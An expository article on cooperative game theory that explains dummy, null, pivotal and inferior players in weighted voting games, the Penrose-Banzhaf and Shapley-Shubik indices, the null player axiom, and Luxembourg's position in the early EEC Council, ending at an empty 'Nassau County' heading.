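# Dummy Players, Pivotal Players and Joint Control: When No One Can Settle an Outcome Alone but a Coalition Can

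## Players, coalitions and what it means to control an outcome

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which the result depends on the choices of several parties. The field is usually dated to 1944, when the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*. Economists, political scientists and philosophers have since applied it to markets, elections and committees. Part of the theory concerns control, that is, who can settle a result alone and which groups can settle it when no single member can.

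*A Look at Power*, a teaching text on voting from Moravian University, describes a committee of three whose members cast 7, 6 and 2 votes. A motion needs at least 10 votes to pass. The first two members have 13 votes between them, so any motion they both support passes. If either of them votes against a motion, it can collect at most 9 votes and fails. The third member's 2 votes therefore never affect the outcome.

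In the game Matching Pennies, two people each put a coin on the table at the same moment, choosing heads or tails. Neither can ensure that the coins match or that they differ, because the result also depends on the other's choice. If the two agree beforehand on what to show, they can bring about either result.

The third committee member and each of the coin players lack control when they act alone, but for different reasons. The committee member's vote never changes the result, however the others vote, so no group gains power by including that member. Writers on voting call such a person a *dummy player*. A coin player's choice decides the outcome once the other coin is down, but the player lacks a partner who will cooperate. Wang (2026) points out in *Beyond Ability*, a paper on the logic of what groups can and cannot bring about, that a coin player is not a dummy. The two conditions are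 easy to confuse because they look the same to anyone who considers only what each person can do alone.

### Who can do what

Game theorists describe games in two ways that bear on control. The one closer to ordinary life is the *game form*. Its *players* can be people, firms, states or parties, as long as each chooses as a single unit. Each player has a set of *actions*. An *action profile* consists of one action for each player, and a rule assigns an outcome to each profile.

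The coin example has two players with two actions each, so it has four profiles. Two of them (both heads and both tails) lead to a match, and the other two lead to a mismatch. In the committee, three members each vote yes or no, which gives eight profiles. The motion passes only in the two profiles where the first and second members both vote yes, and these differ only in the third member's vote.

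Whoever builds the model decides how finely to divide the outcomes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasoning About Power in Games* (2017) illustrates this with a vote of several countries on a border protection scheme. The outcomes might be yes and no, or the number of millions to spend, or a full record of who voted how. No level of description is right in advance, but the choice affects who controls what. If the committee's outcomes included the minutes of the meeting, the third member would control something after all, because that member's vote would decide whether the minutes show a yes or a no beside their name. So a claim about control is always relative to some question, such as whether the motion passes or whether the coins match.

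In both examples the players choose at the same time, without knowing what the others have chosen. When players move in sequence, each chooses a *strategy* instead of a single action. A strategy is a complete plan that specifies what the player will do at every turn that might come up. The rest of the description stays the same, and many writers use "strategy" for both single actions and complete plans.

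A game form leaves out the players' preferences. In the usual version of Matching Pennies, one player wants the coins to match and the other wants them to differ. Adding these preferences to the game form makes it a game. Miller (2007), in *Power in Game Forms*, credits Allan Gibbard with the first explicit use of the concept, in a 1973 proof about voters who misreport their preferences. Miller regards game forms as the right way to represent voting procedures and constitutions. That seems sensible, since a constitution assigns votes and vetoes long before anyone knows what the motions will be.

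### What each group wins

The other description, the *coalition form*, leaves out the actions and gives only the worth of each coalition. A *coalition* is any set of players acting together, from a single player to the *grand coalition* of all players. The *characteristic function*, v, assigns each coalition S its worth, v(S). If three traders can earn 100 euros by working together, their coalition is worth 100.

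Serrano (2007), in *Cooperative Games*, places this description at the end of a series of abstractions. A game tree shows who moves when, and with what information. A table drops the timing and keeps the strategies and their results. The characteristic function drops the strategies as well. (A single number per coalition is enough when money can pass freely among the members; otherwise the function has to list the combinations of payoffs that the coalition can reach.)

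Voting can be modelled as a *simple game*, in which every coalition S either wins, with v(S) = 1, or loses, with v(S) = 0, and adding members never turns a win into a loss. *Enumeration of weighted games with minimum and an analysis of voting power* (2013) gives the usual interpretation, in which players vote on a single bill against the status quo and a winning coalition is one that can pass the bill.

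The committee is a *weighted voting game*, a kind of simple game. Each player has a weight, and a coalition wins when its members' weights add up to at least a fixed number, the *quota*. The standard notation lists the quota and then the weights, [q; w1, ..., wn], so the committee is [10; 7, 6, 2]. Its seven coalitions win or lose as follows.

| Coalition | Combined weight | v |
|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | 7 | 0 |
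| Member 2 | 6 | 0 |
| Member 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Members 1 and 2 | 13 | 1 |
| Members 1 and 3 | 9 | 0 |
| Members 2 and 3 | 8 | 0 |
| All three | 15 | 1 |

Two coalitions win, but the grand coalition would still win without member 3. A *minimal winning coalition* is a winning coalition that loses if any one member leaves, and the committee has only one, made up of members 1 and 2. The minimal winning coalitions determine the whole simple game, because a coalition wins exactly when it contains one of them.

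Weights are a poor guide to who matters. If the committee's quota drops from 10 to 8, a bare majority of the 15 votes, any two members can win together, so the member with 2 votes is as good a partner as the member with 7. *Representation-Compatible Power Indices* (2015) has a similar case, [51; 47, 46, 5, 2], in which any two of the first three players form a minimal winning coalition, even though one of the three has 5 votes and the others have more than 45 each. Different weights can also describe the same game. Doubling every number in [10; 7, 6, 2] leaves the game unchanged, as does replacing it with [2; 1, 1, 0], which makes it clear that the third member has no influence. Shareholders' meetings are weighted voting games, and so are parliaments whose parties vote as blocks.

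The table does not directly show who can block a motion. Members 1 and 2 each lose alone, but no motion passes without both of them, so each has a veto. A coalition can block a motion if the players outside it cannot win by themselves. Member 1 can therefore block, since members 2 and 3 are a losing coalition. Member 3 cannot block a motion, because members 1 and 2 can win by themselves, and cannot pass one alone either.

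### Agreements that bind

The coalition form belongs to *cooperative game theory*. The name is a little misleading, because the players need not be generous or like-minded, only able to bind themselves to a joint plan. The glossary of the Encyclopedia of Complexity and Systems Science (2017) includes binding agreements in its definition of a cooperative game, as a precondition for forming coalitions. The theory mostly leaves open whether a contract, a court or something else makes these agreements binding.

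The distinction between cooperative and non-cooperative games goes back to John Nash's *Non-Cooperative Games* (1951), which described von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory of many-player games as cooperative and started from the opposite assumption, that each participant acts independently and without collaboration. Players in a non-cooperative game may still reach an agreement, but as Serrano puts it, the agreement has to be self-enforcing, meaning that each party must have reason to keep it when the time comes.

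The coin example shows why this assumption matters. Suppose the two players agree to show heads, but one of them wins money when the coins differ. That player gains by showing tails if the other keeps to the agreement. The claim that the two together can guarantee a match therefore describes what happens if both carry out the plan, without predicting that they will. Similarly, the first two committee members' 13 votes pass a motion only if both members cast them for it.

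Using the characteristic function also means assuming, as Serrano explains, that players outside a coalition cannot keep it from getting its worth. This holds in a vote with a fixed quota, because once 10 votes are in favour, no further vote can undo them. The assumption is less safe in other settings. For example, if two fishing fleets agree to spare the stock, a third may catch what they leave. Serrano mentions models that allow for such effects but sets them aside.

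### Control as a guarantee

Controlling an outcome, in the strict sense, means being able to guarantee it. A coalition can guarantee an outcome if its members have a joint action that produces it no matter what the players outside the coalition do. In *Modeling Coalitional Power in Modal Logic*, Pauly (1999) based a formal logic on this idea, for stating and proving what coalitions can achieve.

A player can be likely to get an outcome without controlling it. Suppose one coin player has noticed that the other shows heads nine times in ten. The first player can then expect a match nine times in ten by showing heads, but the other can still prevent a match by showing tails.

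Getting what one wants is also not enough for control. In *Essays on Power, Freedom, and Success*, Braham (2004) distinguishes power, which he defines as the ability to force an outcome, from success, which is getting what one wants. His example is a slave who always wants what his master wants. The slave always succeeds but may be entirely powerless. The third committee member could be in the same position. If that member always agrees with the other two, every vote goes the way the member wants, but it would have gone that way without the member. The philosopher Brian Barry made this distinction in a 1980 essay that asked whether it is better to be powerful or lucky.

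Someone who often gets what he wants by luck can look powerful. In *Is One More Powerful with Numbers on One's Side?*, Ingham and Kolodny (2023) imagine that Jones prays for rain only on mornings when the newspaper forecasts it. It usually rains when he prays and usually stays dry when he does not, but he has no power over the weather. We can see this by holding the morning's forecast fixed and asking what would have happened if he had not prayed. It would still have rained. Ingham and Kolodny are criticizing an argument by the political theorist Arash Abizadeh, who holds that a voter in a lasting majority has more power than one in a lasting minority, because so many others are disposed to vote the same way. They accept that the majority as a group decides every vote, but deny that this gives its individual members much power, since a member who switched sides while everyone else's vote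 stayed the same would lose.

A harder dispute is whether a power that nobody would sensibly use is a power at all. If the committee's quota is 9, the first member can win with either of the others, but the second and third cannot win without the first. Stefan Napel and Mika Widgrén, whose work Braham discusses, considered a game with this structure. The strong player offers one of the weak players almost nothing and, if refused, turns to the other. A rational weak player accepts because a little is better than nothing, so Napel and Widgrén concluded that the two weak players are more or less powerless. Braham, in a chapter written with Manfred Holler, replies that this confuses what players are able to do with what they would choose to do. A weak player can still make the winning coalition lose by leaving it, even with good reasons to stay. On their view, power depends on the game form,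 which is defined without reference to the players' preferences.

Braham and Holler are surely right that preferences don't matter to control understood as a guarantee, because a guarantee has to hold whatever the others do, even if they act foolishly. But preferences are indispensable for predicting who ends up with the spoils. Napel and Widgrén's result also depends on the two weak players having no credible way to hold out together. If they could bind themselves to do so, they could block every motion and make the strong player give them a share of the spoils in return for their votes.

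The guarantee is a demanding standard, and many writers on power ask for less. *Power and Luck* (2012) reports that Barry's definition requires only the ability to change outcomes from what they would otherwise have been, in the direction one desires. A coin player who knows which face the other will show has this ability, because they can choose whether the coins match. The third committee member cannot change the result even if they know exactly how both colleagues will vote.

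## Dummy players, null players and pivotal players

The third member of the committee [10; 7, 6, 2] is what game theorists call a *null player*, one who adds nothing to any coalition. In symbols, player i is null if

v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S) for every coalition S,

where S ∪ {i} stands for S with i added.

A *dummy player*, in the strict sense of the term, satisfies a slightly different equation:

v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S) + v({i}) for every coalition S without i.

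Strict dummies add to a coalition exactly what they are worth alone. A street musician who earns 20 euros a day by herself, and who raises the takings of any band by exactly 20 euros when she joins it, is a dummy but not null. She has something to contribute, but neither she nor the band gains by their playing together. *Luxembourg in the Early Days of the EEC* (2018), a paper on a small country's votes in the European Economic Community, describes this as a lack of complementarities. Every null player is also a strict dummy. (If S is the empty coalition, the null player's equation gives v({i}) = 0, and adding 0 to the right-hand side changes nothing.)

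In a simple game, which models a vote, the two definitions differ in only one case. A player alone is worth either 0 or 1. If v({i}) = 0, the strict dummy's equation is the same as the null player's. If v({i}) = 1, the equation becomes v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S) + 1, and since no coalition is worth more than 1, v(S) must be 0. Every coalition without i then loses and every coalition with i wins, which makes i a *dictator*. So a strict dummy in a vote is either powerless or a dictator and, like the musician, has nothing to gain from partners in either case.

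Some writers use "dictator" more loosely. In the lecture notes *A Special Class of TU games*, a dictator is any player who wins alone, so a game can have more than one. In the game [1; 1, 1], each of the two players can pass a motion without the other. Neither is a strict dummy, because a strict dummy would add its own worth of 1 to the other player's, and the two together are worth only 1.

In their chapter on simple games, von Neumann and Morgenstern remarked that it may happen "that no minimal winning coalition contains a certain player i", but they did not name such a player. In *A value for n-person games* (1953), the mathematician Lloyd Shapley adopted their characteristic function and added a number that their theory lacked, the value to a player of taking part in a game. People need this number to decide whether to enter a game, just as they need to know what a lottery ticket is worth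 to them. Shapley derived it from three axioms, and it is now called the *Shapley value*. According to *Luxembourg in the Early Days of the EEC*, he was presumably also the first to use "dummy player" in the strict sense.

Later authors used the two words interchangeably. *Uniqueness of the Shapley Value* (Neyman, 1989) listed a "null player axiom" among the conditions that define the value, while others called the same condition the dummy axiom. *Inferior Players in Simple Games* (Napel and Widgrén, 2001) treated "null or dummy players" as one group, those who cannot turn any losing coalition into a winning one. That is now the usual meaning in work on voting. The confusion does little harm there, because the two definitions differ only on dictators, who are unlikely to be mistaken for powerless voters. It matters more where money is at stake, because a band that mistook the musician for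 a null player would expect her to contribute nothing.

### The minimal winning coalition test

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's remark implies that a player in a simple game is null exactly when no minimal winning coalition contains that player.

To prove this, suppose that player i belongs to a minimal winning coalition M. By the definition of minimal, M wins but would lose without i. Adding i to the rest of M therefore turns a losing coalition into a winning one, so i is not null.

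For the converse, suppose that i is not null. Then adding i changes the outcome for some coalition S. Since adding members never turns a win into a loss, S loses and S ∪ {i} wins. Now let members leave S ∪ {i} one at a time, as long as the remaining coalition still wins. Player i can never leave, because the remaining members would all come from S, and no subset of a losing coalition wins. Eventually no one else can leave either, and the remaining members form a minimal winning coalition that contains i.

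*A Special Class of TU games* gives the five-player example [10; 7, 4, 3, 3, 1]. Its minimal winning coalitions are {1, 2}, {1, 3}, {1, 4} and {2, 3, 4}. Player 5 is in none of them and so is a dummy. Its single vote could make a difference only to a coalition with exactly 9 votes, and no combination of 7, 4, 3 and 3 adds up to 9. Players 2, 3 and 4 have interchangeable roles in these coalitions, although player 2 has one more vote than the other two.

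The same game illustrates the second half of the proof. Player 1 turns the losing coalition {2, 5}, with 5 votes, into a winning one with 12. Player 5 can leave, since 11 votes are still enough. The coalition would then lose if either player 1 or player 2 left, and {1, 2} is on the list.

Whether a player is a dummy depends on the whole game, so it can change when someone joins. In [4; 2, 2, 1] the third player is a dummy, because the other two together have exactly the 4 votes they need, and either of them has only 3 with the third player. If a fourth player joins with 1 vote and the quota stays at 4, the third player can win with the newcomer and one of the larger players. It is then no longer a dummy, even though its weight is unchanged and its share of the total has fallen. Writers on voting call this the *paradox of new members*.

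### How often a player is pivotal

A player who is not null is *pivotal* for at least one coalition. Player i is pivotal for a coalition S if S loses without i and wins when i joins. Equivalently, the coalition S ∪ {i} wins but would lose if i left. Napel and Widgrén call i a *crucial* member of S ∪ {i} and say that i has a *swing* in it. A winning coalition may have several crucial members or none. When all three members of [10; 7, 6, 2] vote yes, members 1 and 2 are both crucial. At a quota of 8, the same coalition has no crucial member because any two members can win without the third.

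A player can also be pivotal in an *ordering*. Suppose the players join a coalition one at a time until everyone is in. The coalition starts out empty and losing, and ends as the winning grand coalition. Since a new member never turns a win into a loss, the coalition switches from losing to winning exactly once. The player whose arrival causes the switch is pivotal in that ordering. Every ordering therefore has exactly one pivotal player, as Gafni, Lavi and Tennenholtz note in *Worst-case Bounds on Power vs. Proportion in Weighted Voting Games*.

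Counting coalitions leads to one measure of voting power and counting orderings leads to another. The statistician Lionel Penrose proposed the first in 1946, and the lawyer John Banzhaf reinvented it in 1965. With n players, the others can form 2^(n−1) coalitions, counting the empty one. The *Penrose-Banzhaf index* of player i is the share of these for which i is pivotal:

β(i) = (number of coalitions S without i for which i is pivotal) / 2^(n−1)

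Shapley and the economist Martin Shubik introduced the *Shapley-Shubik index* in 1954. It is the Shapley value applied to a simple game, and it equals the share of orderings in which i is pivotal:

φ(i) = the sum, over all coalitions S without i, of [s!(n − s − 1)!/n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

Here s is the number of members of S. The first bracket is the share of all n! orderings in which exactly the members of S come before i, since there are s! ways to arrange the players before i and (n − s − 1)! ways to arrange those after. The second bracket is 1 if i is pivotal for S and 0 otherwise.

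Suppose three shareholders, A, B and C, hold 50, 49 and 1 votes, and a motion needs 51. The game is [51; 50, 49, 1]. A can win with either of the others, but B and C together have only 50 votes and lose.

B and C can form four coalitions, all of them losing: the empty one, {B}, {C} and {B, C}. Adding A makes every one except the empty coalition win, so A's Penrose-Banzhaf index is 3/4. B is pivotal only for {A}, because B loses alone and with C, and A and C win without B. B's index is therefore 1/4, and C's is the same because C is also pivotal only for {A}.

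For the Shapley-Shubik index, one goes through the six orderings.

| Order of joining | Pivotal player |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | B |
| A, C, B | C |
| B, A, C | A |
| B, C, A | A |
| C, A, B | A |
| C, B, A | A |

A is pivotal in 4/6 of them, B in 1/6 and C in 1/6. On either measure, B's 49 votes confer no more power than C's single vote, because B can only help A reach the quota, and one vote is enough for that.

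Changing the quota while leaving the shares alone redistributes the power.

| Quota | Minimal winning coalitions | Penrose-Banzhaf (A, B, C) | Shapley-Shubik (A, B, C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | {A, B} and {A, C} | 3/4, 1/4, 1/4 | 4/6, 1/6, 1/6 |
| 52 | {A, B} | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 |
| 100 | {A, B, C} | 1/4, 1/4, 1/4 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |

At a quota of 52, A and C together are one vote short, so C becomes a dummy and remains one at every quota up to 99. At 100, nothing passes without all three, so the holder of a single share has as much power as the holder of fifty. Gafni and colleagues use the same reasoning for a player with T − 1 votes and a player with 1 vote who face a quota of T. Neither can reach the quota without the other, so their power is equal however large T is.

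The bottom row of the table also shows a difference between the indices. Shapley-Shubik figures always add up to 1, so they show how power is divided among the players, while Penrose-Banzhaf figures have no fixed total. The latter fall to 1/4 at a quota of 100 because, under unanimity, a player is pivotal only when both of the others have agreed.

### Two pictures of how people vote

Napel and Widgrén describe how to derive both indices from the same expressions. Suppose A, B and C vote yes independently, with probabilities a, b and c. With a quota of 51, A is pivotal if at least one of the other two votes yes, which has probability b + c − bc. B is pivotal if A votes yes and C votes no, which has probability a(1 − c). Similarly, C is pivotal with probability a(1 − b).

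If every probability is 1/2, these expressions equal 3/4, 1/4 and 1/4, which is the Penrose-Banzhaf index. If instead all three voters share a single probability t, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, A's expression becomes 2t − t², which averages 2/3. B's and C's each become t(1 − t), which averages 1/6. These averages are the Shapley-Shubik figures.

The Penrose-Banzhaf index treats voters as if each decided by tossing a coin. The Shapley-Shubik index treats them as if they all had the same probability of supporting a motion, with that probability varying between motions and unknown beforehand. Neither assumption is convincing for many real committees, because members belong to parties and vote with their friends. But a dummy's probability of being pivotal is zero however likely the other voters are to support a motion, so the choice of index never affects who counts as a dummy.

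The choice of index can greatly change how much power a player appears to have. *A Special Class of TU games* works through the game [7; 4, 3, 2, 1], in which the largest player has five times the power of the smallest on the Penrose-Banzhaf index and seven times on the Shapley-Shubik index. Gafni and colleagues give a far more extreme case, in which one player has 3,200 votes, 64,000 players have one vote each, and the quota is half the total. The large player holds about 5% of the votes but has a Penrose-Banzhaf index of 0.999999. That index treats each vote as a coin toss, and 64,000 coin tosses will almost certainly split evenly enough for a block of 3,200 to decide the result. Gafni and colleagues also prove that, when weights are whole numbers, a player's Shapley-Shubik index cannot exceed the player's votes divided by the number of players, which is about 5% in this case. Anyone who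 quotes an index as "the" power of a large shareholder should say what it assumes about how people vote.

### Pivotal before the vote and pivotal in it

Both indices describe a player's position before anyone has voted. Hart (2008), in *Shapley Value*, accordingly calls the value an a priori evaluation of a player's prospects. After the vote, one can also ask whether the result would have been different if a particular voter had voted the other way and everyone else had voted as they did.

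In a group of five voters with one vote each and a quota of three, a voter is pivotal when exactly two of the other four vote yes. Those four can vote in 16 ways, 6 of which have exactly two yes votes, so each voter has a Penrose-Banzhaf index of 6/16. If a motion passes by 5 votes to 0, no voter is pivotal in that vote, because the motion would still pass by 4 to 1 if any one of them switched. All five nevertheless had an equal chance of being pivotal before the vote.

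The 32 ways in which five people can vote divide as follows.

| Result | Ways of voting | Pivotal voters in each |
|---|---|---|
| 5–0 or 0–5 | 2 | none |
| 4–1 or 1–4 | 10 | none |
| 3–2 or 2–3 | 20 | the three on the winning side |

In 12 of the 32 cases nobody is pivotal. In the other 20, three people are pivotal, which makes 60 instances, or 12 for each voter. Dividing 12 by 32 gives 6/16 again. The index is thus an average over possible votes, so no single vote has to match it.

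A player can be pivotal in an ordering without being pivotal in the vote as cast. If a motion needs three yes votes and five people say yes in turn, the third speaker is pivotal in that ordering because the third yes meets the quota. But if the third speaker had said no, the fourth speaker's yes would have met the quota instead. The Shapley-Shubik index assigns a pivotal player to every ordering, including orderings of a unanimous vote like this one.

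The chance of being pivotal also depends on how the others are likely to vote. If each of the five votes yes with probability 0.9, the chance that exactly two of the other four do so is 6 × 0.9² × 0.1², or a little under 5%. A committee that nearly always agrees may go years without any member's vote making a difference. Its members are still not dummies, though they could look like dummies from the minutes alone, because the others could vote in ways that would leave the decision to them.

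### Vetoes, dictators and inferior players

A *veto player* is a player without whom every coalition loses. Such a player belongs to every minimal winning coalition, as *A Special Class of TU games* points out, and a dummy belongs to none. The five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council are the standard example of veto players. In [51; 50, 49, 1], A, the player with 50 votes, has a veto but is not a dictator, since A cannot win alone. If a dictator i wins alone and has a veto, every other player is a dummy, because {i} is the only minimal winning coalition.

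The sociologist James Coleman measured the power to block separately from the power to get things done. He divided a player's number of swings by the number of winning coalitions to measure the *power to prevent action*, and by the number of losing coalitions to measure the *power to initiate action*. A dummy has no swings, so it scores 0 on both. With a quota of 51, the three shareholders have three winning coalitions and five losing ones, counting the empty coalition. A has three swings, so it scores 3/3 for preventing and 3/5 for initiating. B and C each score 1/3 for preventing and 1/5 for initiating. At a quota of 100, every shareholder scores 1 for preventing, since each has a veto, but only 1/7 for initiating.

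B and C are not dummies at a quota of 51, but in bargaining theory they can still get nothing, as a dummy would. Suppose winning is worth 1, which the shareholders may divide among themselves. The *core* contains the divisions that no coalition could improve on by acting alone. If B received anything, A and C would have less than 1 between them and could do better by winning without B. The same goes for C, so the only division in the core gives everything to A. *A Special Class of TU games* proves more generally that the core of a simple game gives nothing to players without a veto, and is empty if nobody has one.

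This gap between having a vote that matters and being able to charge for it led Napel and Widgrén to define *inferior players*. Player i is inferior if there is another player j such that

- every coalition in which i is crucial contains j, and
- j is crucial in at least one coalition that does not contain i.

B is crucial only in {A, B}, while A is crucial both there and in {A, C}, so B is inferior because of A. C is inferior for the same reason. A can therefore play B and C off against each other. Every dummy is also inferior, because it is not crucial in any coalition and some other player is crucial in at least one.

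The converse fails in the shareholders' game but holds in any game where exactly one side wins whenever the players split into two camps. Suppose i is crucial in a winning coalition S that contains j. Then S without i loses, so the opposite camp, which now includes i, wins. Without i, that camp loses because S wins. So i is crucial in a coalition that excludes j, and j cannot make i inferior. This argument fails in the shareholders' game because both sides lose when A opposes B and C.

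Napel and Widgrén proposed that a power index should give inferior players zero. They applied this rule to the Penrose-Banzhaf index and called the result the *Strict Power Index*. It assigns 3/4 to A and nothing to B or C. It can also reverse the Penrose-Banzhaf ranking of two players. In one of their examples, with six players and the minimal winning coalitions ABC, ABD, ACE and BDEF, C is crucial in 8 coalitions and E in 6, so the Penrose-Banzhaf index gives C 4/16 and E 3/16. But C always needs A, whereas E can join either A and C or B, D and F. The Strict Power Index therefore gives C zero and leaves E at 3/16.

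An inferior player's position improves once other players can win without the stronger player. In the five-player game [10; 7, 4, 3, 3, 1], player 1 can win with any one of players 2, 3 and 4, much as A can win with B or C. But players 2, 3 and 4 can also win together, so player 1 can no longer play them off against one another, and none of the three is inferior. Player 5 remains a dummy, whose vote cannot help either side win.

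Napel and Widgrén restrict their claim to settings where players can negotiate before they form a coalition and where the number of decisions is finite. Even there, as Braham and Holler show in their reply, an inferior player has some power over the outcome of the vote. Napel and Widgrén count the rotating members of the Security Council as inferior, but if enough of those members vote against a resolution, it fails even if all five permanent members support it. A dummy can never contribute to a defeat like this, because a winning coalition still wins without the dummy's vote.

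### What a null player should get

Shapley asked what a player should expect to receive, rather than how much influence the player has. Under his *null player axiom*, a player who adds nothing to any coalition gets nothing.

One of Shapley's three original axioms, which Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Shapley value* reproduces, concerns *carriers*. A coalition is a carrier if the worth of every coalition depends only on which of the carrier's members it includes. The axiom requires the members of a carrier to share exactly the carrier's worth. Adding a null player to a carrier yields another carrier with the same worth, so the null player must receive zero.

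Current versions usually split this axiom in two. Gonçalves-Dosantos, Martínez and Sánchez-Soriano (2026), in *Null Player Neutrality in TU-Games*, state the result in that form. The Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies four conditions:

- *efficiency*: the payoffs add up to the worth of the grand coalition
- *symmetry*: players who contribute the same to every coalition get the same
- *linearity*: if one adds two games together or multiplies a game by a number, the payoffs change in the same way
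- the null player axiom.

The shareholders' game with a quota of 51 shows how these conditions leave no choice. Let u(AB) be the game in which a coalition is worth 1 if it includes both A and B, and 0 otherwise. Define u(AC) and u(ABC) in the same way. Then

v = u(AB) + u(AC) − u(ABC),

since {A, B} and {A, C} each come out at 1, the grand coalition comes out at 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, and every other coalition comes out at 0. In u(AB), C is null and gets 0, and by symmetry and efficiency A and B get 1/2 each. In u(AC), B is null and gets 0, while A and C get 1/2 each. In u(ABC), everyone gets 1/3. Linearity lets us add up the pieces. A receives 1/2 + 1/2 − 1/3 = 2/3, and B and C each receive 1/2 + 0 − 1/3 = 1/6. These are the figures from the six orderings. The null player axiom enters twice, although nobody in the full game is null.

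One might object that this detour through other games proves too much, since a shareholder may care only about the game at hand. Neyman showed that the axioms still determine the value of a game if one applies them only to that game, its subgames, and whatever one obtains by adding and subtracting these. (A subgame is the same game with only some of the players present.)

A strict dummy contributes the same amount in every ordering, so the Shapley value assigns the player exactly what they are worth alone. The street musician, for example, gets 20 euros whether or not she joins the band.

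Gonçalves-Dosantos and colleagues object to the axiom on ethical grounds. It presupposes that only a productive contribution can justify a share, whereas many people think that need, vulnerability or mere membership can also justify one. Taken literally, the axiom would support excluding unemployed people from social security benefits. This objection concerns how a surplus is divided, and it gives no reason to credit a null voter with influence over a vote, where a score of zero means only that the voter never changes the result.

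The opposite extreme is *equal division*, which gives everyone the same share of the grand coalition's worth regardless of contribution. Gonçalves-Dosantos and colleagues looked for a condition that both rules satisfy and found one they called *null player neutrality*. It requires that if a second game in which player i is null is added to the first, any change in i's payoff depends only on the grand coalition's worth in the second game.

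They proved that efficiency, linearity, symmetry and null player neutrality together allow exactly the rules of the form

α × (equal division) + (1 − α) × (Shapley value),

where α can be any real number. The proof follows the same route as the calculation for the shareholders. In a game such as u(AB), the null player C no longer has to get 0 and may get some amount η. Neutrality, with the help of symmetry, requires η to be the same for every null player in every game of this type. Efficiency and symmetry settle what the others get, and linearity extends the rule to all games. With n players, α equals nη. If η is 0, the Shapley value returns. Without linearity, the new condition is neither weaker nor stronger than the old one, because some rules satisfy each without satisfying the other.

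At a quota of 52, C is null. If winning is worth 1, the Shapley value gives A, B and C 1/2, 1/2 and 0, and equal division gives each of them 1/3. With a weight of α = 1/2 on equal division and 1 − α on the Shapley value, the payoffs are 5/12, 5/12 and 1/6, so C receives something for belonging to the company. α may also be negative, and at α = −1, A and B receive 2/3 each and C loses 1/3.

This is a strange result for an axiom meant to protect people who contribute nothing, and earlier proposals avoid it. In 2013, André Casajus and Frank Huettner required only that a null player should not lose money when the grand coalition's worth is zero or more. Together with efficiency, linearity and symmetry, this rules out negative values of α. In the same year, René van den Brink and colleagues used a condition that links payoffs to productivity and limits α to the range from 0 to 1, which leaves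 only compromises between the Shapley value and equal division. Null player neutrality is more general and isolates what the two rules have in common, but anyone who wants to guarantee that null players do not pay the others has to add that requirement separately.

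## Dummy players in real voting bodies, and how to detect them

The textbook example of a dummy is Luxembourg in the Council of Ministers of the European Economic Community (EEC), a forerunner of the European Union. From 1958 to 1972, Germany, France and Italy each had four votes in the Council, Belgium and the Netherlands had two each, and Luxembourg had one. A proposal needed 12 of the 17 votes, so the Council was the weighted voting game [12; 4, 4, 4, 2, 2, 1].

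Luxembourg could be pivotal only if the other countries in favour had exactly 11 votes in total, which was impossible because each had an even number of votes. The minimal winning coalitions were the three large states together, and any two of them with both Belgium and the Netherlands.

Luxembourg was a dummy because of the even quota as well as its single vote. The other five countries' votes can add up to any even number from 0 to 16, so Luxembourg would have been a dummy at every even quota but pivotal for some coalition at every odd one, such as 11 or 13.

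### When Luxembourg's vote did count

The game above describes only one of the Council's procedures. As *Luxembourg in the Early Days of the EEC* points out, the treaty required 12 votes when the Council acted on a proposal from the European Commission, the Community's executive. For other decisions by weighted vote, at least four of the six states also had to agree. The three large states then had enough votes but needed a fourth state, which could be Luxembourg.

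This is the only coalition in which Luxembourg was pivotal under the stricter rule. With only two large states in favour, a proposal needed both Belgium and the Netherlands to reach 12 votes, so it already had four countries without Luxembourg. Luxembourg's Penrose-Banzhaf index was therefore 1/32 and its Shapley-Shubik index 1/60.

Vetoes weaken the textbook example further, because the formula that made Luxembourg a dummy operated alongside a formal or informal veto for nearly the whole period. Every country had a formal veto during a transition period that lasted until the end of 1965. France began to boycott the Council that year, and the compromise that followed in 1966 gave each member an informal veto over matters that affected its vital interests.

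Luxembourg also had close ties with Belgium and the Netherlands. The three countries, known as Benelux, had agreed on a customs union in 1944 and signed a treaty for a full economic union in 1958. Suppose they settled their position by majority vote among themselves and then cast all five of their votes together. The Council then becomes [12; 5, 4, 4, 4], in which the bloc wins with any two large states, and the three large states can still win without it.

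Now suppose that Germany and France support a proposal and Italy opposes it. The two supporters have 8 votes and need the bloc's 5. If Belgium is in favour and the Netherlands against, Luxembourg decides how the bloc votes, so the proposal gets either 13 votes or 8.

Luxembourg is pivotal in this way whenever exactly two of the three large states and exactly one of its two partners are in favour. There are 3 × 2 = 6 such coalitions. Each has three members and so adds 3!2!/6! = 1/60 to Luxembourg's Shapley-Shubik index, for a total of 6/60, or 0.1. The table gives the index for all six countries.

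| Rule | Each large state | Belgium and the Netherlands, each | Luxembourg |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 votes | 0.233 | 0.150 | 0 |
| 12 votes and four states | 0.217 | 0.167 | 0.017 |
| 12 votes, with Benelux as a bloc | 0.233 | 0.100 | 0.100 |

Whether the bloc reduces the power of Luxembourg's partners depends on the index. On one index, the large states' power doesn't change, so Luxembourg's gain comes entirely from Belgium and the Netherlands, which each lose a third of their power. On the Penrose-Banzhaf index, Belgium and the Netherlands stay at 3/16 each, while Luxembourg rises from 0 to 3/16 and each large state rises from 5/16 to 6/16.

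The result also depends on how the bloc makes decisions. If it had needed four of its five votes to adopt a position, Belgium and the Netherlands together would have decided every position, and Luxembourg would have been a dummy in the bloc and therefore in the Council too. The argument for treating Benelux as a bloc is based on the three countries' shared institutions and joint diplomacy, not on a record of how they voted in the Council.

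*Luxembourg in the Early Days of the EEC* also uses a measure that credits countries for bringing others together. It treats each link between two countries as a player, and when a new link completes a winning coalition, the two countries it connects share the credit. Suppose Germany, France, Belgium and Luxembourg are already in contact and have 11 votes between them. If Luxembourg then brings in the Netherlands, it gets half the credit. Luxembourg scores about 0.10, but this does not show that its vote mattered, because even a dummy gets a positive score when all the players can talk to each other and none is a dictator. The measure may capture Werner's usefulness as a mediator, which is a different kind of influence from voting power.

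### Nassau County

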